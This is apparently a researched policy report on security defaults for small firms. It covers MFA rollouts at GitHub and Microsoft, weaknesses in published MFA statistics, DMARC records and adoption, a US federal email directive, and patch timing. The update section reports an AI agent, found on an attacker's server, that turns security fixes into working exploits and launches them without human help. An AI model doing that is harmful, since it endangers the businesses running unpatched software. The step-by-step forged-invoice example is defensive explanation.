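GitHub gave customers less choice than Google or Microsoft had. From March 2023 it required groups of code contributors to enrol in multi-factor authentication, notifying them by email and a banner on the site. It started with small groups so it could fix problems before going further (*Raising the bar for software security*, 2023).

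According to GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024), nearly 95% of those who received the requirement in 2023 enrolled. Support requests about MFA fell by a third even though many more people were using it, which GitHub credits to research and redesign before the launch. Twenty-eight days after set-up, GitHub asked people to check that their second step still worked. It reports that this helped 25% of users who had made a mistake or lost a method to fix the problem before it locked them out. The check is an upkeep measure that takes each user a few seconds, once.

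Programmers are used to multi-factor authentication tools and many need GitHub for their jobs, so 95% is probably near the highest enrolment a rollout can reach. GitHub counted enrolments and support requests but did not publish how account takeovers changed.

### Passkeys by default in 2026 and 2027

Entra ID, formerly Azure Active Directory, handles logins for Microsoft's business products, so the tile company uses it if its email is on Microsoft 365. Microsoft began making passkeys the default there on 1 September 2026. Its July announcement set a single end date, 1 February 2027, for the text and voice codes that Microsoft itself sends. A notice to administrators, revised on 15 September, gives some users until July 2027 (Microsoft, 2026). Documentation updated on 23 September gives the same dates as the notice (Microsoft, 2026).

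| Date | What happens | What a customer can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2026 | Microsoft starts turning on passkeys for users who may use text or voice codes, and prompts them to register one | Users can skip the prompt; administrators can opt out for a time |
| 30 October 2026 | Administrators can start choosing an outside telecoms company to send codes | Nothing changes for those who do not |
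| 1 February 2027 | Microsoft stops sending codes to most users | Pay an outside company to send them |
| 1 July 2027 | Microsoft stops sending codes to Global Administrators and external users | Pay an outside company to send them |

Until February, Microsoft turns the passkey option on by default and asks people to use it, but they can put it off as often as they like. Microsoft promises in its FAQ, *Sms Voice Retirement* (2026), that nobody will lose their account in February, while the notice to administrators warns of disruption. Both are fair descriptions, since people whose only second step is a text code will keep their accounts but must register a passkey before they can finish logging in. That takes a minute on a recent phone or laptop but may be impossible on an old shared computer.

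The change does not affect authenticator apps, so a fake page can still relay their codes and prompts. It applies first to Microsoft's ordinary public cloud and later to its separate clouds. Azure AD B2C, which businesses use for their customers' logins, is exempt, and its successor, Entra External ID, will change later. The "external users" with the July date are a different group, people from one organisation who have access to another's files. They probably have extra time because Microsoft planned to finish passkey support for them only by the end of 2026.

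Global Administrators control everyone else's account, and Microsoft gives that role to the first person who signs an organisation up. At the tile company, that person is almost certainly the owner. A thief would most want her account, yet it can keep using text codes for five months longer than the bookkeeper's. Microsoft doesn't explain the difference, but it may want to avoid locking out the one person who can let others back in.

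Microsoft defended the change by citing the 54% click rate for AI-written phishing, which comes from the small experiment on student volunteers described above. The argument for passkeys does not depend on that figure, because a relay attack gets past a text code whatever the click rate.

### Why the reported effects differ so much

The well-known effectiveness figures measure different things, mostly because each compares the protected accounts with a different baseline. The last two rows below come from *How Effective Is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Microsoft staff.

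| Reported effect | Accounts protected | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 50% fewer compromised accounts (Kim) | Google's automatically enrolled users and YouTube creators | Apparently the same users before |
| 80% less compromise (Weinert) | 30 million organisations with security defaults | All organisations, including those 30 million |
| 99.22% lower risk (Meyer and colleagues) | Business accounts with MFA | Business accounts without MFA |
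| 98.56% of attacks stopped (Meyer and colleagues) | 7,861 business accounts with MFA and a leaked password | No comparison group |

Google already asked users for extra proof when a login looked suspicious, so they had some protection before they were enrolled in multi-factor authentication. *New research* (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019) describes a year-long study of these checks with New York University and the University of California, San Diego. The study covered 350,000 hijacking attempts on 1.2 million users, according to TechSpot's *Google study shows the importance of recovery phone numbers*. A texted code blocked all the automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of targeted attacks. A prompt on the phone blocked 100%, 99% and 90% respectively, according to the passage quoted in *How Effective Is Basic Account Hygiene at Preventing Hijacking?* (2019).

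So enrolment could only stop attacks that the earlier checks missed. Suppose, for illustration, that thieves with the right password try 1,000 accounts, the existing checks stop 900 of them, and enrolment stops half of the other 100. Google would correctly report a 50% fall, but the two measures together would have stopped 95%. Kim gives neither the period nor a control group, so some of the fall could also come from other improvements at Google or changes in attackers' behaviour.

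Microsoft's 80% figure compares organisations that had security defaults with the average for all organisations, including those that had them, which makes the effect look smaller than it was. If half of all organisations had the defaults and their rate of compromise was 20% of the overall average, the other half must have been at 180%, and the true gap was 89%. Other features of the comparison make the effect look larger. Organisations with security defaults tend to be small and new. Weinert does not specify whether he counted compromised accounts per organisation, but if he did, a firm with six accounts would look safer than one with 6,000 whatever its settings. The defaults also block old login methods, a step Weinert had earlier linked to a 67% lower risk of compromise, so MFA cannot account for the whole reduction.

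**Microsoft's 99.22%.** Meyer and colleagues needed to count account takeovers that nobody had reported, so they borrowed a method that epidemiologists use to count people who avoid being counted, such as drug users. Suppose clinics treated 1,000 drug users last year, and a survey of drug users finds that 10% went to a clinic. There are then about 1,000 ÷ 0.10 = 10,000 drug users. The benchmark is the 1,000 people treated, and the multiplier is 1 ÷ 0.10 = 10.

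In the Microsoft study the benchmark came from specialists who examined the logs of accounts with suspicious activity between 22 April and 22 September 2022. They confirmed 1,525 takeovers of accounts with MFA and 15,195 of accounts without it. The researchers then estimated what share of all takeovers these were, at about 2.57% for accounts with MFA and 0.214% for the others. Dividing gives

- with MFA: 1,525 ÷ 0.0257 ≈ 59,400 takeovers, or 0.0079% of accounts
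- without MFA: 15,195 ÷ 0.00214 ≈ 7.1 million takeovers, or 1.0071% of accounts

and the reduction in risk is 1 − 0.0079 ÷ 1.0071 = 99.22%.

The 99.22% reduction depends heavily on the multipliers, which are about 39 for accounts with MFA and 466 for those without. The percentages imply that the groups were of similar size, some 750 million and 700 million accounts. If the specialists had caught the same share of takeovers in both groups, the reduction would have been about 91%. The 99.22% figure is right only if they were about twelve times as likely to catch a takeover when the account had MFA. That is possible, since organisations with MFA may watch their accounts more closely, but the researchers do not explain the difference. They also do not explain clearly how they estimated the share of takeovers caught in each group. They describe a random sample of all accounts, but the method needs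 a sample of compromised ones, just as the survey in the example has to be of drug users. A few thousand reviewed accounts could not make up 2% of a random sample drawn from hundreds of millions.

The accounts also differed in ways other than MFA. An organisation that requires MFA probably removes old accounts and bans weak passwords too, and the researchers did not adjust for this. A simple comparison will instead make MFA look less effective than it is if people turn it on because criminals are already targeting them. In the survey of Europeans and Americans, the odds of using two-step login were 1.3 times as high among people who had suffered online fraud, and 1.5 times as high among those who had received phishing emails.

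**Leaked passwords.** The 98.56% figure is the most convincing of the four because it needs no multiplier and no comparison with other people's accounts. Meyer and colleagues took 128,000 accounts whose passwords had leaked and found 7,861 with MFA on which attackers had definitely tried the password. Without MFA, the correct password would usually have been enough to get in. MFA failed on 1.44% of these accounts, or about 113. The failure rate was 1.66% for text codes and just under 1% for Microsoft's app. The researchers call text codes "40.8% less effective", but that percentage compares failure rates, and text codes still stopped more than 98% of these attacks.

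Those attackers had only a password, so the figure measures how well MFA works against password spraying and reused passwords, not how well a code protects against a relay page. The data are from 2022, before the sharp rise in device-code phishing that Microsoft has since reported.

Another common statistic, that over 99.9% of hacked accounts lacked MFA, depends on how many people use MFA as well as on how well it works. If 9% of users have MFA, 91% of hacked accounts would lack it even if it did nothing. If 99.9% lacked it, the risk for users with MFA was (0.1 ÷ 9) ÷ (99.9 ÷ 91), or about 1% of the risk for other users. That is a 99% reduction, which leaves ten times as many hacked accounts among MFA users as a 99.9% reduction would.

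### Evidence from outside the login companies

Insurers' data are the main alternative, because insurers learn which customers made a claim. Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker, compared its claims records with questionnaires that American and Canadian customers filled in about their own security, as Computer Weekly reported. The main result for MFA, according to Guy Carpenter's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, is that it has a strong effect "only when implemented fully". This supports the worry about firms that protect only some accounts. But the result is a correlation between claims and firms' own answers, and a firm that has MFA everywhere is likely to be well run in other ways.

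*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (Woods and Seymour, 2023) reviewed the studies that measure how well security controls work. The most effective control was finding and closing off systems exposed to the internet, followed by prompt updates. MFA ranked lower. That order may suit a company with its own servers, which has many systems to expose, better than it suits the tile company. The tile company keeps its mail and files in somebody else's cloud, so the login is most of what an attacker can reach.

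Providers could easily collect better evidence. GitHub enrolled people in groups, and Microsoft is introducing its passkey default gradually. A provider that chose at random who goes first, then compared takeovers in the early and late groups, would avoid nearly all of the problems above. Until somebody publishes such a comparison, the safest reading is that any MFA stops almost all attacks that rely on a password alone, and considerably fewer of those in which the victim logs in through the attacker's page. The 50% assumed earlier for a default login code is cautious for the present mix of attacks, but it could become realistic if attackers respond to wider MFA by moving to relays.

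### Objections to turning it on for everyone

**People get locked out.** In a Google experiment, 38% of users did not have their phone with them when asked to prove who they were, and another 34% could not remember their secondary email address. Google gave this as its reason for not requiring this proof at every login. Büttner and Gruschka found that 10 of 94 Google users and 17 of 91 Apple users could lose access to their account if they lost a single item, nearly always their phone.

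A second factor also helps people get back into their accounts. On Microsoft's consumer accounts, the share of people who recovered a forgotten password without help rose from under 20% to over 90%, because the company had a registered phone or address to check against. Having two methods matters most, such as a passkey on the laptop and another on the phone. GitHub's redesigned enrolment made users 47% more likely to set up at least two. Microsoft sensibly recommends that organisations keep two emergency administrator accounts, but few organisations without security staff will have heard this advice. A prompt to add a second method during enrolment would reach far more of them.

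**Some people have no smartphone.** Text codes work on even the oldest mobile phones, which is a good reason to keep them for households. GitHub kept them but steered people towards other methods, and text codes' share fell by almost a quarter in a year. GitHub concedes that the industry still needs an option for people who have no phone or cannot install software on the computer they use. Microsoft is removing text codes only from business logins, where employees usually have a computer that can hold a passkey. Employees without such a computer can use a security key, a small device that plugs into a computer. Microsoft once required some users to register a phone first, but they can now begin with a passkey.

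I expect removing text codes would do a business more good than harm, because attackers can use a relay page to ask for a code if text codes are kept as a fallback. An elderly person who would otherwise have only a password is better off with the text code.

**Staff share accounts.** Three people at the tile company may use one password for the "info@" mailbox, and when a code goes to one person's phone, the other two have to wait for it. Firms usually get around this by switching MFA off for that account. Most business mail services let several people open the same mailbox from their own logins, which solves the problem and lets the firm remove a former employee's access without changing everyone's password. However, someone has to know the feature exists and set it up, because a default setting can't do that for them.

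One objection to providers turning on MFA is that their customers lose the choice. Few organisations opted out of security defaults in the early months, and those that did mostly wanted stricter or more detailed rules. Weinert reported in 2022 that most organisations left the defaults on. They may have been content with them, or people may just rarely change settings, which is why defaults work. A stronger reply to the objection is that when a business owner turns MFA off and is attacked, much of the loss can fall on her own customers, who had no say in her decision.

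Microsoft's motives also deserve some suspicion, because when it stops sending text codes it stops paying for them. Customers who want to keep the codes will usually pay an outside company for each message. Microsoft gives security as its main reason, and text codes are indeed weak. Passkeys cost customers nothing extra, so only those who cannot or will not switch will pay, and some of them will be organisations with old equipment and little money.

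**Thieves steal the session instead.** Once the bookkeeper has logged in, her browser holds a session cookie, and malicious software on her laptop can copy it. The thief can then open her mailbox without a password, code or passkey. The "remember this device" box, which makes MFA bearable from day to day, allows a related attack. *Simple But Not Secure* (2024), an analysis of two-factor systems, describes how a thief who copies the cookie behind that box can pose as a trusted device and skip the second step, though he still needs the password.

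Passkeys stop a relay page from obtaining a session, but they do not help if the laptop is already infected. They also do not stop device-code phishing, because the victim logs in on the real site. In 2024 GitHub was considering tying each session to the device that started it, so that a copied cookie would not work on another device. Until such protection is common, automatic updates are important for keeping laptops free of malware, and customers still need the payment check.

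## Email authentication: what mailbox providers' rules achieved

Microsoft can turn on MFA for the tile company because it runs the login, but the company's owner has to set up email authentication by publishing three short records under her domain name. Since 2024 the largest mailbox providers have pressed domain owners to publish these records by threatening to reject mail from bulk senders that lack them. Many more domains now have the records, but more than half of published DMARC policies are still set to request no action against forged mail.

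### A forged invoice, step by step

Suppose the tile company owns the domain hilltop-tiles.example and rents its mail service from a large provider. The domain's records are in the Domain Name System (DNS), the public directory computers use to find a domain's website and mail servers.

| Record | Where it sits | Content |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | `hilltop-tiles.example` | `v=spf1 include:mailhost.example -all` |
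| DKIM | `s1._domainkey.hilltop-tiles.example` | `v=DKIM1; k=rsa; p=MIIBIjANBg...` |
| DMARC | `_dmarc.hilltop-tiles.example` | `v=DMARC1; p=none; rua=mailto:reports@hilltop-tiles.example` |

In the SPF record, "include" adds the mail provider's servers to those allowed to send for the domain, and "-all" marks every other server as unauthorised. The DKIM record holds a public key. The mail provider signs each outgoing message with the matching private key, so a receiver can check who signed it and whether it has changed since. In the DMARC record, "p" is the policy and "rua" is an address for reports.

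An email has two sender addresses. The reader sees the "From" address. Mail servers use another, the envelope address, which most readers never see. A fraudster who wants to bill one of the company's customers can use the difference:

1. He registers cheap-parcels.example and gives it an SPF record and a DKIM key of its own. He then writes an invoice with accounts@hilltop-tiles.example as the "From" address and his own domain in the envelope.
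2. The customer's mail server checks SPF for the envelope domain. The fraudster's server is on the fraudster's list, so SPF passes.
3. The server checks the DKIM signature against the key of cheap-parcels.example, and that passes too.
4. For DMARC, the server compares the "From" domain with the domains that passed. Neither belongs to the tile company, so DMARC fails, and the server looks up the tile company's policy.

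SPF and DKIM alone would therefore have let the invoice through as properly authenticated. DMARC also requires at least one of the domains that passed to match the one the reader sees, which is called alignment. By default a subdomain counts as a match, so real mail from post.hilltop-tiles.example would align.

The policy determines what happens next. The last column of the table covers a real invoice the company sends through accounting software that nobody has set up to sign for the company's domain.

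| Policy | Forged invoice | Real invoice from the accounting software |
|---|---|---|
| none | Delivered, unless a spam filter catches it | Delivered, unless a spam filter catches it |
| quarantine | Goes to the spam folder | Goes to the spam folder |
| reject | Refused | Refused |

Receivers do not have to follow the policy. The current standard, published in May 2026 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, lets them weigh it with other evidence, partly because some genuine mail also fails. According to DMARCTrust's *New RFC 9989 for DMARC and updated guidance for postmasters* (2026), receivers should now treat "reject" as "quarantine" by default. That makes the two enforcement settings more alike, although a customer expecting an invoice may well look for it in the spam folder.

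Subdomain settings can undo an enforcement policy. If the domain's owner leaves out the "sp" setting, subdomains get the same policy as the main domain. If the owner sets it to "none", a fraudster can write from billing.hilltop-tiles.example, even if that subdomain does not exist, and receivers will take no action. The new standard adds a separate setting for subdomains that do not exist, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026). The simplest choice for a small firm is to leave both settings out.

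The other is an SPF list that is too long. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck, 2023) used data from early 2023 on 12 million domains and found that 34.7% allowed more than 100,000 internet addresses to send their mail. Many of those addresses can belong to a hosting company that rents servers to anyone. A fraudster who rents a server there may be able to send mail that passes SPF, and therefore DMARC, for the tile company's domain. The tile company cannot shorten the list because its host maintains it.

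### Why owners stay at "none"

An owner who changes her DMARC policy from "none" to "reject" risks having her own invoices blocked, while her customers get most of the benefit. Before she changes it, she needs to know every service that sends mail in her company's name, such as the accounting software, the newsletter service and the website's booking form. She is supposed to learn this from DMARC reports, which participating mail providers send, usually once a day, with counts of the messages they saw from her domain and whether each source passed authentication. But the reports are data files meant for software to read, and nobody at the six-person tile company would know what to do with them.

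Some failures are beyond her control. If a customer forwards mail from an old address to a new one, the forwarding server is not on the tile company's SPF list, so the message passes DMARC only if its DKIM signature is intact. Mailing lists often break that signature by adding a footer or changing the subject line. According to an IETF document that ZyTrax reproduces, restrictive policies cause problems for many mailing lists. For this reason the new standard advises against "reject" for domains where ordinary people have mailboxes and suggests "quarantine" instead, according to PowerDMARC's *DMARC RFC 9989, 9990 and 9991*. The tile company can therefore sensibly stop at "quarantine".

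Sean Kamath, who runs mail servers for his family's domains, gave similar reasons in a comment on an article by Artem Berezin, who measures email infrastructure. Google already put much of his mail in spam, he feared that "quarantine" would make things worse, and he had no time to process reports. Berezin replied that properly aligned mail was safer than it felt and that setting up a way to read the reports took one evening. He also suggested applying the policy to 25% of messages at first, using the "pct" setting. The standard had dropped that setting in May 2026, so a receiver that follows the new version may apply the policy to all of Kamath's mail. A tile company's owner has little chance of keeping up if even a specialist's advice can be out of date within months.

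### The rules for bulk senders

Google announced its rules in October 2023, in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. Yahoo introduced similar rules at the same time, and Microsoft followed in May 2025. All three sets of rules apply to senders of about 5,000 or more messages a day to one provider's users. Google counts mail from all of a domain's subdomains together, and a sender that reaches the threshold once remains a bulk sender permanently.

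Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* sets out the main duties of bulk senders. They must use both SPF and DKIM, with at least one aligned with the "From" domain, and publish a DMARC record. They must also put a one-click unsubscribe link in marketing mail and keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3%. Google enforced the DMARC requirement no earlier than June 2024. Google, Yahoo and Microsoft all recommend DMARC reports but do not require them. Google and Yahoo accept a DMARC policy of "none" as a starting point, while Microsoft recommends "reject".

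Google penalises some failures more heavily than others. Bulk mail that fails alignment may bounce or go to spam, and Google has been rejecting more of it since November 2025. For a missing DMARC record, Google's FAQ lists only the loss of Google's help with delivery problems, though it also includes an error code for slowing down such mail.

These rules barely affect the tile company. It sends perhaps fifty messages a day, so no provider requires it to publish anything. A fraudster who sends a few dozen false invoices in its name is also below the limit, so Google does not require his mail to align. Google's rules also cover only mail to personal Gmail accounts, so they do not apply if the customer is another firm that uses Google Workspace, Google's service for organisations. In a survey by Mailgun, a company that sends bulk email for others, 36.9% of senders did not know the rules existed,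 though little had changed for those with low volumes.

The providers probably required no more than a DMARC policy of "none" because their only sanction is to refuse mail. If they refused all mail from domains without an enforcement policy, they would block many newsletters and receipts that their users want, and those users would soon complain.

### What the rules changed

Google reported in 2023 that unauthenticated mail to Gmail users had fallen by 75% since it began requiring some form of authentication in 2022. For 2024 it reported a further 65% fall, or 265 billion fewer messages, and 50% more bulk senders following good practice. The 2024 figures come from a *Forbes* article quoted in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, published by Valimail, which sells DMARC services. If 265 billion was 65% of the earlier volume, about 143 billion unauthenticated messages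 still arrived. If the two falls used the same measure, less than a tenth of the 2022 volume remained.

A large fall in unauthenticated mail is plausible, because other measurements show many domains publishing authentication records at about the right time. But this does not show that fraud fell. "Some form of authentication" includes authentication of the sender's own domain, so the forged invoice in the example would have counted as authenticated. Part of the fall must also come from honest senders fixing their settings, which makes forgeries easier to spot but doesn't remove any.

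Länge, Ballreich and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology scanned the DMARC records of the 100,000 most popular domains daily from April to December 2025 (*From Matrix to Metrics*, 2026). They recommend a policy of "reject" for the domain and its subdomains, applied to all mail, with an address for reports. The share of domains with that setup rose from 13.1% to 14.8%, while the share with any DMARC record rose from 55.6% to 58.4%.

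Over the eight months, 89.33% of the domains changed nothing. Some already used the recommended setting, but most had no record or a weak one. If the recommended setting kept gaining 1.7 percentage points every eight months, it would take nearly fourteen more years to reach half of these domains.

About 4,100 domains published their first DMARC record during the study. Some 63% of them began with a policy of "none", and half of those gave no address for reports, so their owners could not learn what would happen if they began enforcement. Such a record meets the mailbox providers' requirement but does nothing else. Microsoft's rule took effect in the second month of the study, but adoption kept rising at the same rate. Popular domains that send a lot of mail had probably already met the same demand from Google.

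In 185 cases, a domain with no record adopted an enforcement policy with reports, short of the full "reject" setting, and then went back to no record. The researchers suspect that the policy had blocked too much real mail, but they did not ask the owners. Their "no record" group also includes domains whose records they temporarily could not read.

Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* measured the top million domains on 18 July 2026. Of the 458,467 domains with a DMARC record, about 215,000 (46.9%) enforced it on all mail. That share had fallen by 0.44 percentage points in thirty days, which may be noise. The most common record, used by 58,064 domains, contained only the version number and the policy "none". Another 32,682 domains had the same text without the final semicolon. These starter records, which give no address for reports, made up about a fifth of all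 the DMARC records.

The proportion was almost the same in the Karlsruhe data for April 2025, when 47% of valid records enforced a policy on all mail. The samples differ, so the match doesn't prove that enforcement has stalled, but it fits Berezin's description of a plateau. EasyDMARC (2026), which sells DMARC services, reports that the number of enforcing domains is rising. It had reached 411,935 among 1.8 million domains, or 44% of those with a record. The number can rise while the share falls if most new records start at "none".

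EasyDMARC also found that over 80% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, enforced a DMARC policy, while more than half of the Inc. 5000, a list of fast-growing private companies, still had theirs set to "none". Small firms are probably further behind, since popular domains adopt DMARC more often than less popular ones. The providers' rules worked well at getting domains to publish a DMARC record, but much less well at getting them to adopt a policy that stops a forged invoice.

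### An order that required rejection

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set stricter rules for other parts of the federal government. On 16 October 2017 it issued Binding Operational Directive 18-01, a compulsory order to civilian agencies. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes the text as *BOD 18-01*. Agencies had 30 days to submit a plan and 90 days to publish SPF and DMARC records, with a DMARC policy of at least "none" and an address for reports. Within a year they had to set the policy to "reject" on every domain they had registered and every host that sent mail. They reported progress every 30 days, and DHS checked their public records with its own scans.

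The figures from before the order come mainly from companies that sell email security. Agari's *Twenty-Five Percent of Email "From" U.S. Federal Agencies is Fraudulent or High-Risk* covered more than 1,300 federal domains in October 2017. Nearly 82% had no DMARC record, 9% had a record with the policy set to "none", and 9% enforced a policy. *Half of Federal Agencies on Track with DHS Email Requirement*, a Valimail press release on PR Newswire, gives similar starting figures, with 18.5% having a record and 4% rejecting fake mail. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes a DHS official who put the share with a record at 20% before the order and 87% within a year.

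Proofpoint and Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* (2018) both give vendors' counts for the period after the order. Fortra now owns Agari. The best evidence is in *Information Technology* (2020), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress and used the results of the DHS scans.

| Count | Domains with a record | Domains at "reject" |
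|---|---|---|
| Agari, October 2017 | 18% | under 10% |
| Proofpoint, later in 2018 | 74% | 62% |
| Fortra, October 2018 | 85% | at least 74% |
| GAO, May 2019 | 99% | 92% |

The counts around the deadline disagree because each company used its own list of federal domains. Axios' *Many government agencies miss email security deadline* (2018) combined two of them and found at least 851 domains that met the requirement and at least 564 that did not, so about 60% complied. At the Executive Office of the President, 13 of the 25 domains tested had no DMARC record. Compliance was therefore far short of the order's requirement at the one-year deadline, but the share of domains set to "reject" rose from under 10% to 92% in nineteen months. There was no comparison group, but the general trend shows no rise close to that size.

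The same audit found that in May 2019 only 7% of 83 agencies met every email and web requirement on all their domains. That test is strict, because one faulty server fails a whole agency, and one agency had 262 email domains and 2,848 web hosts. Staying compliant was also a problem. Between October 2018 and May 2019, three agencies reached full compliance and three others lost it. A separate GAO review found that 21 of 23 agencies had not sufficiently carried out the email order by September 2018, a month before the deadline.

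A federal agency differs from the tile company in several ways. DHS had legal power over the agencies, knew which domains they owned, and could check compliance from outside without relying on questionnaires. The agencies also had technical staff or contractors. According to Proofpoint, the share of agencies doing the DMARC work in-house rose from 39% to 56% during 2018. An agency could also lose some real mail while it adjusted its settings without putting anyone's wages at risk, but a small firm whose invoices disappear for a fortnight may be unable to pay its staff.

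Having technical staff doesn't seem to be enough without an order to fix email authentication. *The Coverage Gap* (Mellafe, 2026) examined 915 organisations that Chile has designated as vital, including banks, power companies and hospitals, and found faults in the email authentication of 84%. Chile has no equivalent of the American directive. The paper contrasts the 84% with over 99% adherence among US agencies, but the American figure matches GAO's for valid records. The American figure for "reject" policies is 92%, and the paper's category of faults may cover more than a missing enforcement policy, so the true contrast is smaller, though still large.

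### Letting the mail host set the record

Nobody can order millions of small firms to study DMARC reports, and writing to them achieves little. Czybik and colleagues emailed 111,951 operators of domains with faulty SPF records, and two weeks later 3.3% of the faulty records were correct. The companies that host small firms' mail may have a better chance of getting the records corrected.

In Berezin's snapshot, Google (21.8%) and Microsoft (16.8%) together received the mail of 38.6% of the popular domains that accept mail. The next named provider had 1.9%. The share of such domains running their own mail server fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% by July 2026. Small firms are less common in a list of popular domains, so their figures may differ.

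Google and Microsoft are also among the largest receivers of mail, so they see much of the mail, real and forged, that arrives under a customer's name. Either could tell the tile company's owner that all her real mail had passed for three months and that it would move her domain to "quarantine" in two weeks unless she objected. This would copy Microsoft's approach to MFA, spare her from reading reports, and reach firms that no rule for bulk senders covers.

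The mail host does not always control the DNS record, which is usually managed by the company that sold the domain name. The owner would have to give the host permission to change the record or paste in one line herself. The host would also have to look for rare senders. Software that sends the company's tax documents once a year might not appear in three months of data, so the owner would need an easy way to change the policy back to "none".

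This would make small firms slightly more dependent on two companies that already have a great deal of power over email. Berezin points out that an outage, a change in filtering or a policy decision at either one affects a large part of the internet at once, and that a rejected message is lost. Independent operators are already affected, as Kamath's trouble with Google's spam filter shows. A default DMARC policy would add little to the dependence because the record stays under the customer's own domain, any receiver can act on it, and it keeps working if the customer changes mail host and updates SPF and DKIM. These firms already rely on the two companies for email, and the policy would protect them better.

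### Fraud that DMARC does not stop

Fraudsters forged exact domains on a large scale before enforcement. Agari reported that 90% of the 400 government domains it monitored were subject to fraudulent or unauthorised use between April and October 2017, though "unauthorised" can include real mail from badly configured services. Enforcement prevents exact-domain forgery, but determined fraudsters then switch to other methods.

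A fraudster impersonating Hilltop Tiles can register the lookalike domain hilltop-tlles.example, with an "l" for the "i", and publish valid SPF, DKIM and DMARC records for it, so that a fake invoice passes every check. He can also send from any free mail account and set the display name to "Hilltop Tiles Accounts", which is the only sender information many phones show. The IETF's DMARC standard excludes both methods from its scope.

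As a rough calculation, suppose that half of all false invoices forge the exact domain and that enforcement stops 90% of those. If targets enforced a policy at the same rate as popular domains, 21.5%, DMARC would now stop about 10% of false invoices (0.215 × 0.5 × 0.9). If every domain enforced a policy, it would stop 45%, and less once fraudsters moved to lookalike domains. The 50% and 90% are invented, but because so few domains enforce a policy, stronger DMARC policies at small firms would help more than any refinement of the standard.

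An email that a thief sends from the bookkeeper's real mailbox also passes all three checks (SPF, DKIM and DMARC), because the company's own mail host signs it with the company's key. The customer's remaining protections are to phone the supplier or rely on a bank's check that the name on the new account matches the payee.

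## Software updates: automatic installation, hosted services and warnings

An attacker who finds a flaw in the tile company's software doesn't need the bookkeeper's password or a convincing email. Suppose the company's website runs on WordPress, a free program for building websites, with a plug-in that takes bookings, and a small office firewall lets the owner connect from home. Anyone on the internet can reach all three, and nobody at the company is responsible for installing the updates they need.

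### From a flaw to an attack

A flaw usually goes through these steps:

1. Someone finds it, perhaps a researcher, the supplier or a criminal.
2. An honest finder tells the supplier privately, and both keep quiet while the supplier writes a fix.
3. The supplier releases the fix in an update and publishes a description of the flaw.
4. Attackers compare the old code with the new to see what the fix changed, then write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in.
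5. The customer installs the update.

A customer who reaches step 5 before attackers finish step 4 is safe from that flaw. No update can prevent a zero-day attack, in which criminals use a flaw before the supplier has a fix.

AI speeds up step 4 most visibly. *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) describes a program called exploit_agent that Google's threat researchers found on an exposed server. Whenever a widely used web application received a security fix, the program worked out from the changed code what had been wrong, wrote an exploit and launched it without human help. A WordPress site is an obvious target for such a tool. Step 2 is also less secret than it was. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an unpublished flaw when he had only a rough idea of what it was.

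Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* reports figures from the security company Rapid7 on the time between a flaw's publication and its entry in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use. In 2025 the median fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. Some of that fall may be because CISA lists flaws sooner.

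Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026) says that Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, put the average time to exploit at minus seven days, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the fix. A few flaws that criminals exploited for months before a fix can lower this average a lot, so it does not mean that most updates arrive too late. The press release for Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), describes the change in time to exploit as "from months to mere hours" but gives no measurement.

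The table counts the days on which a machine is open to attack through one flaw, taking the release of the fix as day 0. The second row uses 43 days, the median time that organisations needed to finish installing a fix in Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the full study. (Verizon counts from the day a scan finds the flaw, so the real delay is probably longer.)

| Customer installs the fix | Attacks start on day 28 | Attacks start on day 5 | Attacks start 7 days before the fix |
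|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0 days | 0 days | 8 days |
| Day 43 | 15 days | 38 days | 50 days |

When attacks start on day 5 instead of day 28, exposure more than doubles for the customer who is slow to install the update, while the customer who installs it on day 1 is still safe.

### Exploited flaws overtake stolen passwords

Verizon, an American telecoms company, bases its study on cases from almost a hundred police forces, investigators, insurers and other contributors. The 2026 edition covers October 2024 to November 2025. Attackers first got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, and by using stolen credentials in 13%, down from 22%. Some of the fall in stolen credentials comes from a new category for attackers who talk their victims into helping them. Under the old categories, stolen credentials would have accounted for 16%, and exploited flaws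 would still have ranked first.

MFA remains just as important, because attackers often use a stolen password later in a break-in. When Verizon counted credential abuse at any stage, it appeared in 39% of breaches, more than any other method Verizon compared.

Among organisations with fewer than 1,000 staff, 26% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, 13% with stolen credentials and 9% with phishing. These organisations made up about 96% of the ransomware victims whose size Verizon knew. That is slightly less than their share of all firms, which is well over 99% in Britain and the United States, although Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) calls the effect on small organisations disproportionate.

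The sample may not represent the tile company well either. Every breach of a small organisation in it involved an outside attacker who wanted money, and Verizon gathered many of the cases in bulk from extortion campaigns. The sample therefore probably gives too much weight to ransomware and too little to a thief who diverts one invoice. The cost of the worst cases is clearer. Verizon's *Cybersecurity insights for SMBs* (2026), which draws on about 70,000 insurance claims, reports that the worst 2.5% of breaches cost small and medium businesses more than 7% of their revenue, which is over £42,000 for a firm with a turnover of £600,000.

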